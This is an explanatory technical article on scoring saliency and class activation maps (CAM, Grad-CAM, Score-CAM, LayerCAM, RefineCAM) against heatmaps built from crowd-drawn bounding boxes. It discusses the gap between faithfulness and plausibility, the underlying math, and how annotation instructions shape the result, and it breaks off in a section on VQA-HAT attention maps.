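# Crowd-Annotated Bounding Boxes as Human Ground Truth for Evaluating Saliency and Class Activation Maps

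## What is compared with what, and why

Crowd-annotated bounding boxes are rectangles that many people draw on the same image, each marking the part that one person considers important. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, use these boxes to evaluate saliency maps. A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number for its importance to a classifier's output and is usually displayed as a coloured overlay on the image. To evaluate a map, researchers count how many boxes cover each pixel and measure how much the map differs from the heatmap of these counts. This gives them a numerical score instead of a visual impression that the map looks about right, but whether the score is suitable depends on what they want to know.

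### The classifier and the map

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and puts out one score for each class it can name. For ImageNet, the photo collection behind most of this literature, that usually means 1,000 classes, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe. A last step called softmax turns the scores $S_c$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

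$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

People usually read $P_c$ as the classifier's confidence in class $c$. It doesn't include a location in the image or a reason for the prediction. *How Can One Choose the Best CAM-Based Explainability Method for a CNN* (Costa, Moura and Alvim, 2026) lists typical outputs. For one photograph of a chihuahua, the top class was "Chihuahua" at 52.3%, and the other 999 classes shared the rest. For another chihuahua, the top class was "soft-coated wheaten terrier" at 6.6%.

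The location comes from an explanation map, which is the saliency map being evaluated. In *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the classifier is a function $f$ from an image to a list of class scores. A saliency method is a second function $E$ that takes the image $I$ and the classifier and returns one number per pixel, $S = E(I, f)$. The map describes how the classifier handles the image, so a different classifier should in general give a different map for the same image.

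Most maps also belong to a single class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map (CAM). A CAM adds up the late internal maps of a convolutional network, which is a neural network that slides small filters across the picture. In the paper's photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" shades the round upper part and the map for "palace" shades the flat part below.

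So the map amounts to a claim that can be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a heatmap for a language model as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant than others to the model's decision. Many methods produce such maps, and their results can differ. Costa and colleagues computed nine maps per photograph that were similar but not the same, so somebody has to choose between them. They write that people commonly print a few side by side and compare them with the object by eye.

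### Why nobody can look up the answer

For a natural photograph, there is no record of which pixels mattered to the network, so a saliency map can't be checked directly against one. A researcher with access to the network can print every multiplication it performs, but turning those millions of multiplications into a ranking of pixels is the job of the saliency method being tested.

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, call ground truth in real datasets "fundamentally ill-defined" because the right explanation depends on what the particular network has learned, which nobody knows beforehand. They give the example of a bird species that appears only in front of trees. Anyone can trace the object extent, which is all the pixels the bird occupies, but the network may have learned to use the trees.

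Artificial images bring researchers closer to knowing which parts of an image a classifier used. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, filled and empty, onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class, and the classifiers still reached about 99% accuracy. A map that highlights the background is therefore wrong. The design doesn't show which part of the shape mattered, since one corner is enough to tell a square from a circle. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects more generally that a network may not use the features that the designers of the data intended. Replacing the trained network with hand-written rules, an approach that *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) reviews, makes the correct explanation known, but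 only for a toy system.

Human boxes fill this gap for ordinary photographs, although annotators cannot see inside the network. Costa and colleagues use the boxes because they hypothesize that a method is better and more useful the closer its maps come to the way people see a picture.

### The procedure in five steps

1. *Pick images.* Usually these are photographs with one clear subject that the classifier labels correctly. Costa and colleagues drew 20 chihuahua pictures and dropped the three that their network got wrong.
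2. *Collect boxes.* Each annotator draws a bounding box, an upright rectangle that marks a region of the image. The wording of the request matters a great deal, because "box the dog" and "box what tells you it is a chihuahua" are different tasks.
3. *Count the boxes into an annotation heatmap.* Each pixel gets the number of annotators whose box contains it. Rescaling then brings the counts into the range from 0 to 1.
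4. *Compute the explanation maps.* Each saliency method runs on the same classifier and the same images, and its output gets the same size and range as the heatmap.
5. *Measure the distance.* A formula turns the two grids of numbers into one number per map. A smaller distance means closer agreement with the annotators, and sorting the distances gives a ranking of methods.

Suppose an image is a strip of five pixels, where the leftmost shows snow, the next the edge of a dog, and the last three the dog itself. Three people draw boxes, one over pixels 2 to 5, one over 3 to 5, and one over 3 and 4. The pixels fall inside 0, 1, 3, 3 and 2 boxes respectively, and dividing by the largest count gives a heatmap of 0, 0.33, 1, 1, 0.67. For an explanation map with the values 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1, 0.5, the absolute differences from the heatmap add up to 0.3. For a second map, with the values 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1,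 0, they add up to about 3.8, so the first map is much closer to the human annotations.

The method departs from ordinary box annotation at step 3. ImageNet already has boxes, which must be as small as possible while including every visible part of the object. One worker draws the box, a second checks it, and a third looks for objects that the others missed. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) reports that this was significantly more efficient than having several workers box the same object and averaging the results. This process suits ImageNet's purpose because each object has a correct box and disagreement is error. An annotation heatmap keeps the disagreement as information about what matters, for example when 45 of 50 people include a dog's face and five include its tail.

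### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the classifier in the five-pixel example recognises huskies by the snow, because its training photographs showed huskies in snow and other dogs on grass, and the snow was the easier cue. Then the second map is the accurate one, even though it scored much worse.

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation map shows what the classifier relied on. *Plausibility* is how well the map agrees with what people think matters. The map that shades the snow is faithful but implausible. If the map shaded the husky instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think this combination may be the worst when someone acts on the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

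A slightly different definition of plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure this by how closely the explanation resembles human highlights, and sometimes by asking people directly. The two methods can give different results. For example, someone who boxed a dog's face may still be convinced by a map that shades the whole dog.

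The snow example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would catch it. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, the classifier predicted "Wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. Of 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning, ten trusted the classifier after seeing only its predictions, and three still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations were useful because they highlighted the snow instead of the animals, so they would have scored terribly against boxes that a crowd drew around the animals.

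### One score, three questions

In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) find no consensus on what saliency maps are for. This helps explain why people use agreement with human annotations to answer different questions: whether the map is faithful, whether the classifier uses sensible evidence, and whether people will accept the map.

Faithfulness is the hardest of these to get from the score. A small distance is evidence that the map is faithful only if the classifier relied on the regions that people marked, and usually nobody knows whether it did. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all. Some recent work separates faithfulness from agreement with annotations. Zhang and colleagues use a different test for each. Their faithfulness test adds pixels back to the image in the map's order of importance and tracks the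 classifier's response. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, collected clicks from 100 people on the suspicious parts of fake pictures, merged them into masks and compared the output of 16 explanation methods with those masks. They state that they measure plausibility. They also say that the methods' faithfulness was thoroughly established in the original publications, which is too strong a claim.

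Judging the classifier requires the opposite assumption, that the map is accurate, so that one can ask whether the evidence it highlights is any good. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2021) uses overlap with annotations this way to sort large sets of images and find unusual ones. In one example, the network correctly labels an electric locomotive although the map and the box don't overlap; it seems to have relied on the surrounding train tracks. The paper cites several others that question whether saliency methods represent model behaviour reliably, and calls this "an orthogonal issue" to its own. Setting that issue aside is reasonable for a tool that helps an analyst decide where to look, but not for a verdict on the classifier, because if the map were wrong about the tracks, the conclusion about the network would be unsupported. The 3.8 in the five-pixel example could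 come from a good map of a bad classifier or a bad map of a good one.

Researchers can find out whether people will accept a map by asking them. Costa and colleagues had a second group of participants pick the map that best explained each picture. But acceptance has its own problems as a standard. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a classifier that detects tumours in X-rays by a small cross that happens to appear at the bottom of every positive image. Most viewers would think a map that correctly shades the cross is a bad map. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, also found biases in how users rate saliency explanations.

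### From one box to fifty

The first comparisons between saliency maps and human boxes mainly tested localisation rather than the quality of explanations. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) asked whether a network trained only on image labels could also find the object. They turned each saliency map into a box and entered the ImageNet localisation contest, where their top-5 error was 46.4%. This means that for 46.4% of images, none of five guesses had both the right class and a well-placed box. The winner, which did train on locations, had an error of 29.9%. Zhou and colleagues reduced the error to 37.1% with class activation maps. In its basic form, their method kept the region above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around its largest connected piece. Both studies used ImageNet's tight box around the whole object as the reference, although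 Simonyan and colleagues had already warned that a saliency map might capture only the most discriminative part.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) changed both the task and the number of annotators. On 100 ImageNet pictures, ten people outlined the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. Their freehand contours were added together to make a weighted mask. Compared with this mask, explanations from LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, had a precision of 0.39 (the share of the highlighted area that people had also marked) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of the people's area that LIME also highlighted). Mohseni and Ragan attributed the low precision to irrelevant regions in LIME's output. They may be right, but the classifier could also have been using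 those regions. Jacovi and Goldberg later listed the paper among those that do not specify the criterion being tested.

In 2026, Costa and colleagues returned to bounding boxes, with 50 annotators per image, and kept the counts. They had first converted each map into a box, an older approach, but abandoned this because the best threshold (the cut-off that decides which pixels count as highlighted) varied with the method and the image. Thresholding also discarded most of the information in the map. The older approach is still used elsewhere. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, applied it to seven saliency methods on nearly 2,000 artworks, tried a range of thresholds and reported each method's best result, then asked people with art-historical training what they thought of the maps.

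## How class activation maps and other saliency maps are computed

All nine maps that Costa and colleagues compared with their annotation heatmaps are class activation maps, which means weighted sums of a network's late feature maps. Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, write such a sum as

$$L^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k$$

where $A_k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $c$ is the class and $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight. The methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. On ResNet-50, the network that Costa and colleagues used, some of these differences disappear.

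### Feature maps, pooling and the linear layer

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low where it is absent. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and deeper ones to larger patterns such as an ear or a snout. The grids are smaller in deeper layers, and ResNet-50 turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 positions each.

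Two more steps lead to the class scores. *Global average pooling* replaces each feature map with its mean, $F_k$. A *linear layer* then multiplies each mean by a weight $w_k^c$, which the network learned for class $c$ during training, and adds up the products. With $Z$ positions per feature map (49 in ResNet-50), this gives

$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

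The linear layer also adds a constant for each class, but the constant has no location, so the maps ignore it. Zhou and colleagues built the original CAM on the fact that the order of the two sums doesn't matter:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A_k(i,j)}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ is the class activation map. Its mean over all positions is the class score, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions.

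For example, a network might have two feature maps with four positions each. The first responds to dog ears, with values 4, 2, 0, 0. The second responds to grass, with values 0, 1, 2, 5. For the class "dog", the weights are 2 and −1. The maps' means are 1.5 and 2, so the score is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 2 = 1. The CAM is 8, 3, −2, −5, and its mean is also 1. The first position raised the score the most, and the last lowered it the most. Software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation.

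CAM needs a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, because otherwise no single weight connects a feature map to a class. Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet and retrain the networks. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed this restriction by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient

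$$g_k(i,j) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

is the rate at which the class score changes when one value in a feature map changes slightly. It exists for any number and kind of layers between the feature maps and the score. Grad-CAM has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Take the score of one class, before softmax, and compute its gradient for every value in those feature maps.
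3. Average the gradient over the positions of each feature map. This average is the feature map's weight.
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set all negative results to zero.

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} g_k(i,j), \qquad L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because the negative values probably belong to other classes in the image. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

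On ImageNet localisation, Grad-CAM with an unmodified VGG-16 had an error of 56.5% when only the network's first guess counted, against 57.2% for CAM on an altered VGG-16. With five guesses, CAM was slightly ahead, at 45.1% against 46.4%. The altered network was worse at classification, with a top-1 error of 33.4% instead of 30.4%. Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM, and its main advantage was that it worked on existing networks.

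### Four changes to the gradient weights

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, even if the gradient is large at one position and negative at another. Later methods use the gradient differently.

*Grad-CAM++* starts from a complaint that matters for comparisons with bounding boxes. According to *Grad-CAM++* (2017), Grad-CAM often fails to cover the whole of a single object. The new method ignores negative gradients and gives each position its own coefficient:

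$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_k(i,j)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g_k(i,j)), \qquad a_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{2 + g_k(i,j)\sum_{p,q} A_k(p,q)}$$

The general definition of $a_k$ contains second and third derivatives. It reduces to this shorter form if the score first goes through an exponential function and the layers after the feature maps are piecewise linear. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues give an example using a photograph of several swans. Grad-CAM mainly highlights the two most visible swans, while Grad-CAM++ also highlights one that is only partly in view.

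*XGrad-CAM* averages the gradient too, but positions where the feature map is strongly active count for more:

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} g_k(i,j)\,\frac{A_k(i,j)}{\sum_{p,q} A_k(p,q)}$$

*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) derives its formula for the map from two requirements. Conservation requires the map's values to add up to the class score. Sensitivity requires a feature map's total contribution to equal the drop in the score when that feature map is removed. For most networks, the formula satisfies these requirements only approximately.

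*LayerCAM* doesn't average at all. It multiplies each value of a feature map by the gradient at the same position, after setting negative gradients to zero:

$$L^c_{\text{LayerCAM}}(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(g_k(i,j))\,A_k(i,j)\right)$$

This is useful in earlier layers, where the gradient can vary a lot across the image.

*Smooth Grad-CAM++* adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages the results. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) describes this as averaging finished heatmaps. *Interpretability methods*, the TorchCAM documentation, instead gives a formula that averages the derivatives inside $a_k$. TorchCAM is the open-source library from which Costa and colleagues took all nine methods, and it uses four noisy copies by default. Its documentation also mentions a "personal correction" to the published formula,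 so two programs with the same method name may produce different maps.

### Masking the image and running the network again

Score-CAM finds its weights by experiment. It enlarges one feature map to the size of the image, rescales it to values between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. This keeps the places where the feature map is active and fades the rest. The network then classifies the masked image. After doing this for every feature map, Score-CAM turns the class scores into weights with a softmax:

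$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{S_c(X \odot H_k)}}{\sum_m e^{S_c(X \odot H_m)}}$$

Here $X$ is the image, $H_k$ is the rescaled feature map and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The documented formula first subtracts the score of a baseline image, but this doesn't change the weights, because softmax cancels a number subtracted from every score. The weights are always positive, and the exponential makes them very unequal. For example, a feature map whose masked image scores 5 points higher than another's gets 148 times the weight.

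Score-CAM is slow because it runs the network once for every feature map, or 2,048 times to produce one saliency map on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. TorchCAM's benchmark used the smaller ResNet-18, which has 512 feature maps in its last block. On a laptop GPU, Score-CAM took about 305 milliseconds and Grad-CAM about 4. On the CPU alone, Score-CAM took almost seven seconds.

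SS-CAM and IS-CAM repeat this procedure many times. SS-CAM adds random noise to each mask and averages the resulting scores. With TorchCAM's default of 35 noisy versions per mask, one map on ResNet-50 takes 71,680 runs of the network. The default noise has a standard deviation of 2, while mask values range only from 0 to 1, so each noisy mask is mostly noise.

*IS-CAM* (2020) increases the strength of each mask in steps and averages the scores. The default of ten steps requires 20,480 runs of the network. One version of TorchCAM's source code uses a running total of the step sizes, so the strengths are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and so on up to 5.5. Six of the ten steps therefore multiply the masked image by more than 1, which gives the network inputs far outside the range of normal photographs. If a ranking uses this code, IS-CAM's position depends on this scaling as well as on the method itself.

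Costa and colleagues sort the nine methods into gradient-based and activation-based ones, and define the activation-based methods as those that use modified copies of the image. They put CAM in this group, although it doesn't modify the image and only reads weights the network already has.

### LIME, SHAP and XRAI

Three other methods appear in studies of human agreement. They assign importance to regions of the image and don't use feature maps.

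LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, first divides the image into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. It makes many copies of the image with random patches hidden and records the classifier's output for each copy. Then it fits a linear model that predicts this output from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient in this model is its importance. The result depends on how the software divides the image, and it can change from run to run because the patches to hide are chosen at random.

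SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, scores each patch of an image using the Shapley value from game theory. If the patches are revealed one at a time, a patch's importance is the change in the model's output when it appears, averaged over every possible order. These values add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for a fully hidden one. Twenty patches have more than a million combinations of hidden and revealed patches, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations.

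XRAI, introduced by Kapishnikov and colleagues at Google in 2019, starts from integrated gradients, a method that gives each pixel a value by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. XRAI divides the image into overlapping segments of several sizes and adds them to the map one by one, starting with those whose pixels have the highest average value. The edges in its maps therefore follow the contours of the picture, unlike those in a class activation map.

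### Why some of the maps are the same

ResNet-50 ends in average pooling and one linear layer, so its class score at the last block is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)$$

Differentiating this with respect to a single value of a feature map gives

$$g_k(i,j) = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The position $(i,j)$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If one value in feature map $k$ rises by 1, the map's mean rises by $1/Z$ and the score rises by $w_k^c/Z$, whether the position shows the dog's ear or an empty corner.

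Grad-CAM takes the mean of these 49 gradients. XGrad-CAM takes a weighted mean, with weights that add up to 1. The gradients are all equal, so both means are $w_k^c/Z$, and both methods produce the same map:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{Z} A_k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(M_c)$$

This is CAM with negative values clipped and the result divided by 49. The division has no effect once the software rescales the map to a peak of 1. If a feature map is zero everywhere, its XGrad-CAM weight is undefined, but that feature map contributes nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues had pointed out that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM on such networks. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* later proved in an appendix that CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are the same on these networks, up to a constant.

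The same substitution simplifies the other gradient methods:

| Method | Weight on any network | Weight at the last block of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | $w_k^c$, if it exists | $w_k^c$ |
| Grad-CAM | mean gradient | $w_k^c/49$ |
| XGrad-CAM | mean gradient, weighted by activity | $w_k^c/49$ |
| LayerCAM | positive part of the gradient at each position | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k^c)/49$ |
| Grad-CAM++ | sum of positive gradients with coefficients $a_k$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k^c)/(2 + w_k^c F_k)$ |
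| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | as Grad-CAM++, with derivatives from noisy copies | as Grad-CAM++ |

LayerCAM is then the same as CAM without the feature maps that have negative weights. In the ears-and-grass example, Grad-CAM gives 1, 0.38, 0, 0 after rescaling, and LayerCAM gives 1, 0.5, 0, 0. They differ at the second position, which shows both an ear and some grass, because only Grad-CAM subtracts the grass. Before rescaling, LayerCAM's values are never lower than Grad-CAM's. This may make its maps broader, which would help them match boxes that enclose a whole animal.

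Grad-CAM++ also drops the negative weights. Because the score is divided among 2,048 feature maps, $w_k^c F_k$ is usually small compared with 2, so in theory the method is close to LayerCAM. The noise in Smooth Grad-CAM++ doesn't change the weights, because $w_k^c/49$ is the same for every image. The maps can still differ if an implementation computes the feature maps from a noisy copy of the image.

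CAM and Grad-CAM differ only in the clipping, which can visibly change the map. Rescaling the example's unclipped CAM to run from 0 to 1 gives 1, 0.62, 0.23, 0. The third position now looks mildly important, even though it counted against "dog". Although the CAM formula in TorchCAM's documentation includes clipping, the source code has a line that turns clipping on for Score-CAM but not for CAM, so the library's CAM maps probably keep their negative values.

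The proof holds for the output of the last block, which goes straight into the pooling, but not for the last convolution inside that block. That convolution is followed by an addition and a ReLU, and the gradient there is zero wherever the ReLU outputs zero, so it varies by position. TorchCAM's default is the "last non-reduced convolutional layer", which could mean either. The documentation's examples for ResNet-18 use `layer4`, the whole last block, and ResNet-50 has the same structure at that point. If Costa and colleagues used this layer, two of their nine methods, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM, produced identical maps. Participants picking the best map for each picture could then only choose between those two at random.

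A search can also find weights that make the map agree with human annotations. SyCAM, a program by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, builds weight formulas from a set of allowed operations and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen measure, such as overlap with a human-drawn mask. On a chest X-ray with COVID-19, the resulting map matched the mask better than Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM did. But if the network didn't rely on the marked region, scoring by overlap favors formulas that make it look as if it did.

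### Forty-nine values for fifty thousand pixels

ResNet-50 halves the width and height of its grid five times, from 224 to 7, so a map from the last block contains 49 independent values. Interpolation computes all 50,176 pixels from them. Each value stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth outline in the coloured overlay comes from the interpolation and adds no information about the network.

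The centres of neighbouring squares are 32 pixels apart, which limits how well any such map can match a box. The map takes 32 pixels to fall from 1 to 0, while a single box drops from 1 to 0 at its edge. Even if that edge lies exactly halfway between the two centres, the absolute differences along each row that crosses it add up to about 8, the same as if eight pixels were completely wrong. A heatmap of many boxes has softer edges when annotators disagree about where the object ends, so this error is smaller.

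After many layers of filters, each of the 49 values can depend on pixels from most of the image. A high value at one position means the network detected a pattern there, but some of the pixels that caused it may lie outside the corresponding square.

Zhou and colleagues found signs that a finer grid improves localisation. Their modified GoogLeNet, with a 14 by 14 grid, had a top-5 localisation error of 43.0%, against 49.3% for the original with a 7 by 7 grid, although the original classified images more accurately. They attributed the original's higher localisation error to its coarser grid. This is plausible, but the modified network also had an extra convolutional layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resolution.

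Selvaraju and colleagues added detail without changing the network. Their Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map. The pixel-level map shows fine structure such as a cat's stripes but looks almost the same for every class, so the class-specific information comes from the Grad-CAM map.

In 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues proposed RefineCAM, which gets the detail from earlier layers of the same network. These have finer grids, for example 56 by 56, but their maps are noisy and less specific to the class. RefineCAM computes a map at a chosen early layer $l$ and at deeper layers, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

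$$L^c_{\text{RefineCAM}} = \prod_{l' \ge l} L^c_{l'}$$

RefineCAM then rescales the product of the early and deep maps to between 0 and 1. If the deep map gives 0.9 to two neighbouring pixels on a dog and the early map gives them 0.8 and 0.1, the products are 0.72 and 0.09, so a sharp edge appears where the deep map had none. A background pixel with 0.9 in the early map and 0.05 in the deep one falls to 0.045. RefineCAM works with any CAM method.

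Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ARCC, their own combined measure of faithfulness, stability and compactness. On ResNet-18, RefineCAM raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 and that of Score-CAM from 0.37 to 0.54. On Swin-Tiny, a different type of network, the score of Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.15 to 0.07, and Guided Grad-CAM scored worse on all four networks. Each baseline was the same method applied at the earliest layer, where its maps are noisiest, so the gains don't establish that RefineCAM beats the usual map from the last layer.

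Part of the gain may also come from the measure. ARCC gives higher scores to maps that highlight less, and multiplying numbers below 1 tends to shrink the highlighted area. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which ranks the pixels in the same order because it is a root of the same product. It scored lower than the product for four of the five methods, for example 0.70 instead of 0.74 for LayerCAM. The faithfulness part of ARCC depends only on the ranking, so this difference must come from the other two parts.

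RefineCAM also can't restore a region that a deeper map left out, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. If the coarse map from the last block misses the dog's tail, the refined map will miss it too.

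## How people are asked to mark what matters, and what their marks measure

The human heatmap that an explanation map is compared with depends on the task people were given. Suppose three groups look at a photograph of a woman holding a chihuahua. One group boxes the dog, another outlines whatever explains the label "chihuahua", and the third just names the animal while a camera records where they look. The first group's heatmap will cover the whole dog, and the second's will probably peak at its head. The third's may also have a bright spot on the woman's face. The same explanation map could score well against one of these heatmaps and badly against another.

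### Boxes around the whole object

ImageNet's boxes record object extent. Under the rule in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, annotators draw a tight box around all visible parts of an object, so the result depends little on their opinion. The organisers considered boxing the full estimated extent, including the likely position of a person's hidden legs, but rejected this because annotators would disagree about the hidden part.

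Quality control was strict. The workers who checked other people's boxes also received images for which the organisers already knew the right answer. In a test on ten categories with 200 images each, 99.2% of the boxes were visibly tight, and 97.9% of the images had a box around every object of the class.

Accurate boxes take time to draw. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, give median times of 25.5 seconds to draw one ImageNet box and 9 seconds to verify it. The median rises to 55 seconds when redrawing rejected boxes is included. Drawing is slow because the corners of a tight box usually lie outside the object, so people guess a corner and then adjust it. In extreme clicking, the annotator clicks on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points, and software computes the box. This took about 7 seconds, and the boxes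 were as good as conventionally drawn ones. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports an average of 7.4 seconds per box for a much larger collection, in which 90% of the boxes came from extreme clicking.

Papadopoulos and colleagues let people start only after they passed a test on five images, in which all twenty clicks had to land close enough to the right points. Each later batch of ten images contained a hidden test image, and people could not submit the batch if any of their clicks on that image was wrong.

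All these checks need a correct answer. A researcher can use an exact outline of a dog to find its topmost point, but not to determine which part makes it recognisable as a chihuahua. Researchers who collect diagnostic regions can therefore catch careless annotators, but they have no correct answer to compare with the careful annotators' marks.

Even whole-object boxes involve some judgement. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and box the objects in them. The researchers first asked for every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, and the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then asked for objects that stand out on first viewing instead.

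They also found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 33.3% of the images showed objects from more than one class. This matters for anyone who takes images and labels from ImageNet. One photograph labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, and if annotators have to mark what explains "pier" in it, their marks will mean little.

They also cropped each image to its largest box, and the accuracy of EVA-02, the best classifier they tested, fell from 91.4% to 80.6%. Some of this loss probably comes from the unusual format, since the classifier learned from full images. The rest suggests that it also uses what the box leaves out.

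### Outlines of what explains the label

Mohseni and colleagues wanted people to mark the diagnostic region instead. They showed people an image with its label and asked them to lasso the "salient area(s) that explain the target 'object' in the image". Their benchmark has 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC, an older collection of photographs with 20 classes, and 100 from ImageNet. Ten people outlined areas in each image, and the benchmark combines their outlines into a weighted mask, as in Mohseni and Ragan's 2018 study.

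The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Mohseni and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. Each worker viewed training slides, which stayed on the screen for at least two seconds each, and then worked through 12 images. The first two images were the same for everyone and served as practice and as an attention check. The other ten went into the benchmark. Workers earned $0.40 for the whole set, an average of about $10 an hour, which implies that they spent roughly 12 seconds per image. Not counting the website's fees, an outline cost about 4 cents, and the ten outlines for one image cost about 40 cents.

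As expected, annotators tended to outline the face on animals and people, whereas an ordinary object mask (an exact cut-out of the object) gives a paw the same weight as an eye. But the word "salient" in the instructions is ambiguous. It can mean eye-catching, and a bright red collar can catch the eye without explaining why an animal is a dog. Another part of the instructions asked for the regions "most representative" of the object, which is a different criterion from being eye-catching.

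Mohseni and colleagues told annotators to stay on the object, then cut away any marks outside an exact object mask to correct for shaky hands. This also deleted any background that annotators had marked on purpose. An explanation map that shades the water around a boat will therefore lose points even if annotators thought the water helped to identify the boat.

In one comparison, the wording of the instructions affected evaluation scores less than one might expect from such different tasks. Mohseni and colleagues scored Grad-CAM maps for 100 cat and dog photographs against both the merged outlines and plain object masks. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90, although a statistical test showed that they weren't interchangeable. However, the cut-away background made the two references more alike, and cats and dogs often fill much of the picture.

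Annotators also need to know what the label refers to. Schneider asked 33 people, mostly students, to mark named things in seven paintings. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, participants often marked other mourning women as the Virgin Mary. In a painting by Petrus Christus, "girdle" refers to a red wedding girdle hanging over the edge of a shop counter, but far more people marked the belt around a woman's waist. Adding more annotators of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they share the mistake. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that for very specific categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten labels from a crowd.

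### Showing someone else where to look

Another approach is to blur the image and let people sharpen the parts they need. *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) used this to build VQA-HAT, a collection of human attention maps. Participants saw a blurred photograph and a question about it, such as how many players are visible, and rubbed with the mouse to sharpen the places that would help answer it. Repeated rubbing made a place sharper, so one person produced a graded map instead of a yes-or-no region. Participants could also sharpen the background, which they had to do for a question about the type of floor.

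Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. They then gave the partly sharpened images to new people and checked how often these people answered correctly:

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, original image, question and answer | 71.2% |
| *For comparison: second group saw the full original* | 80.0% |

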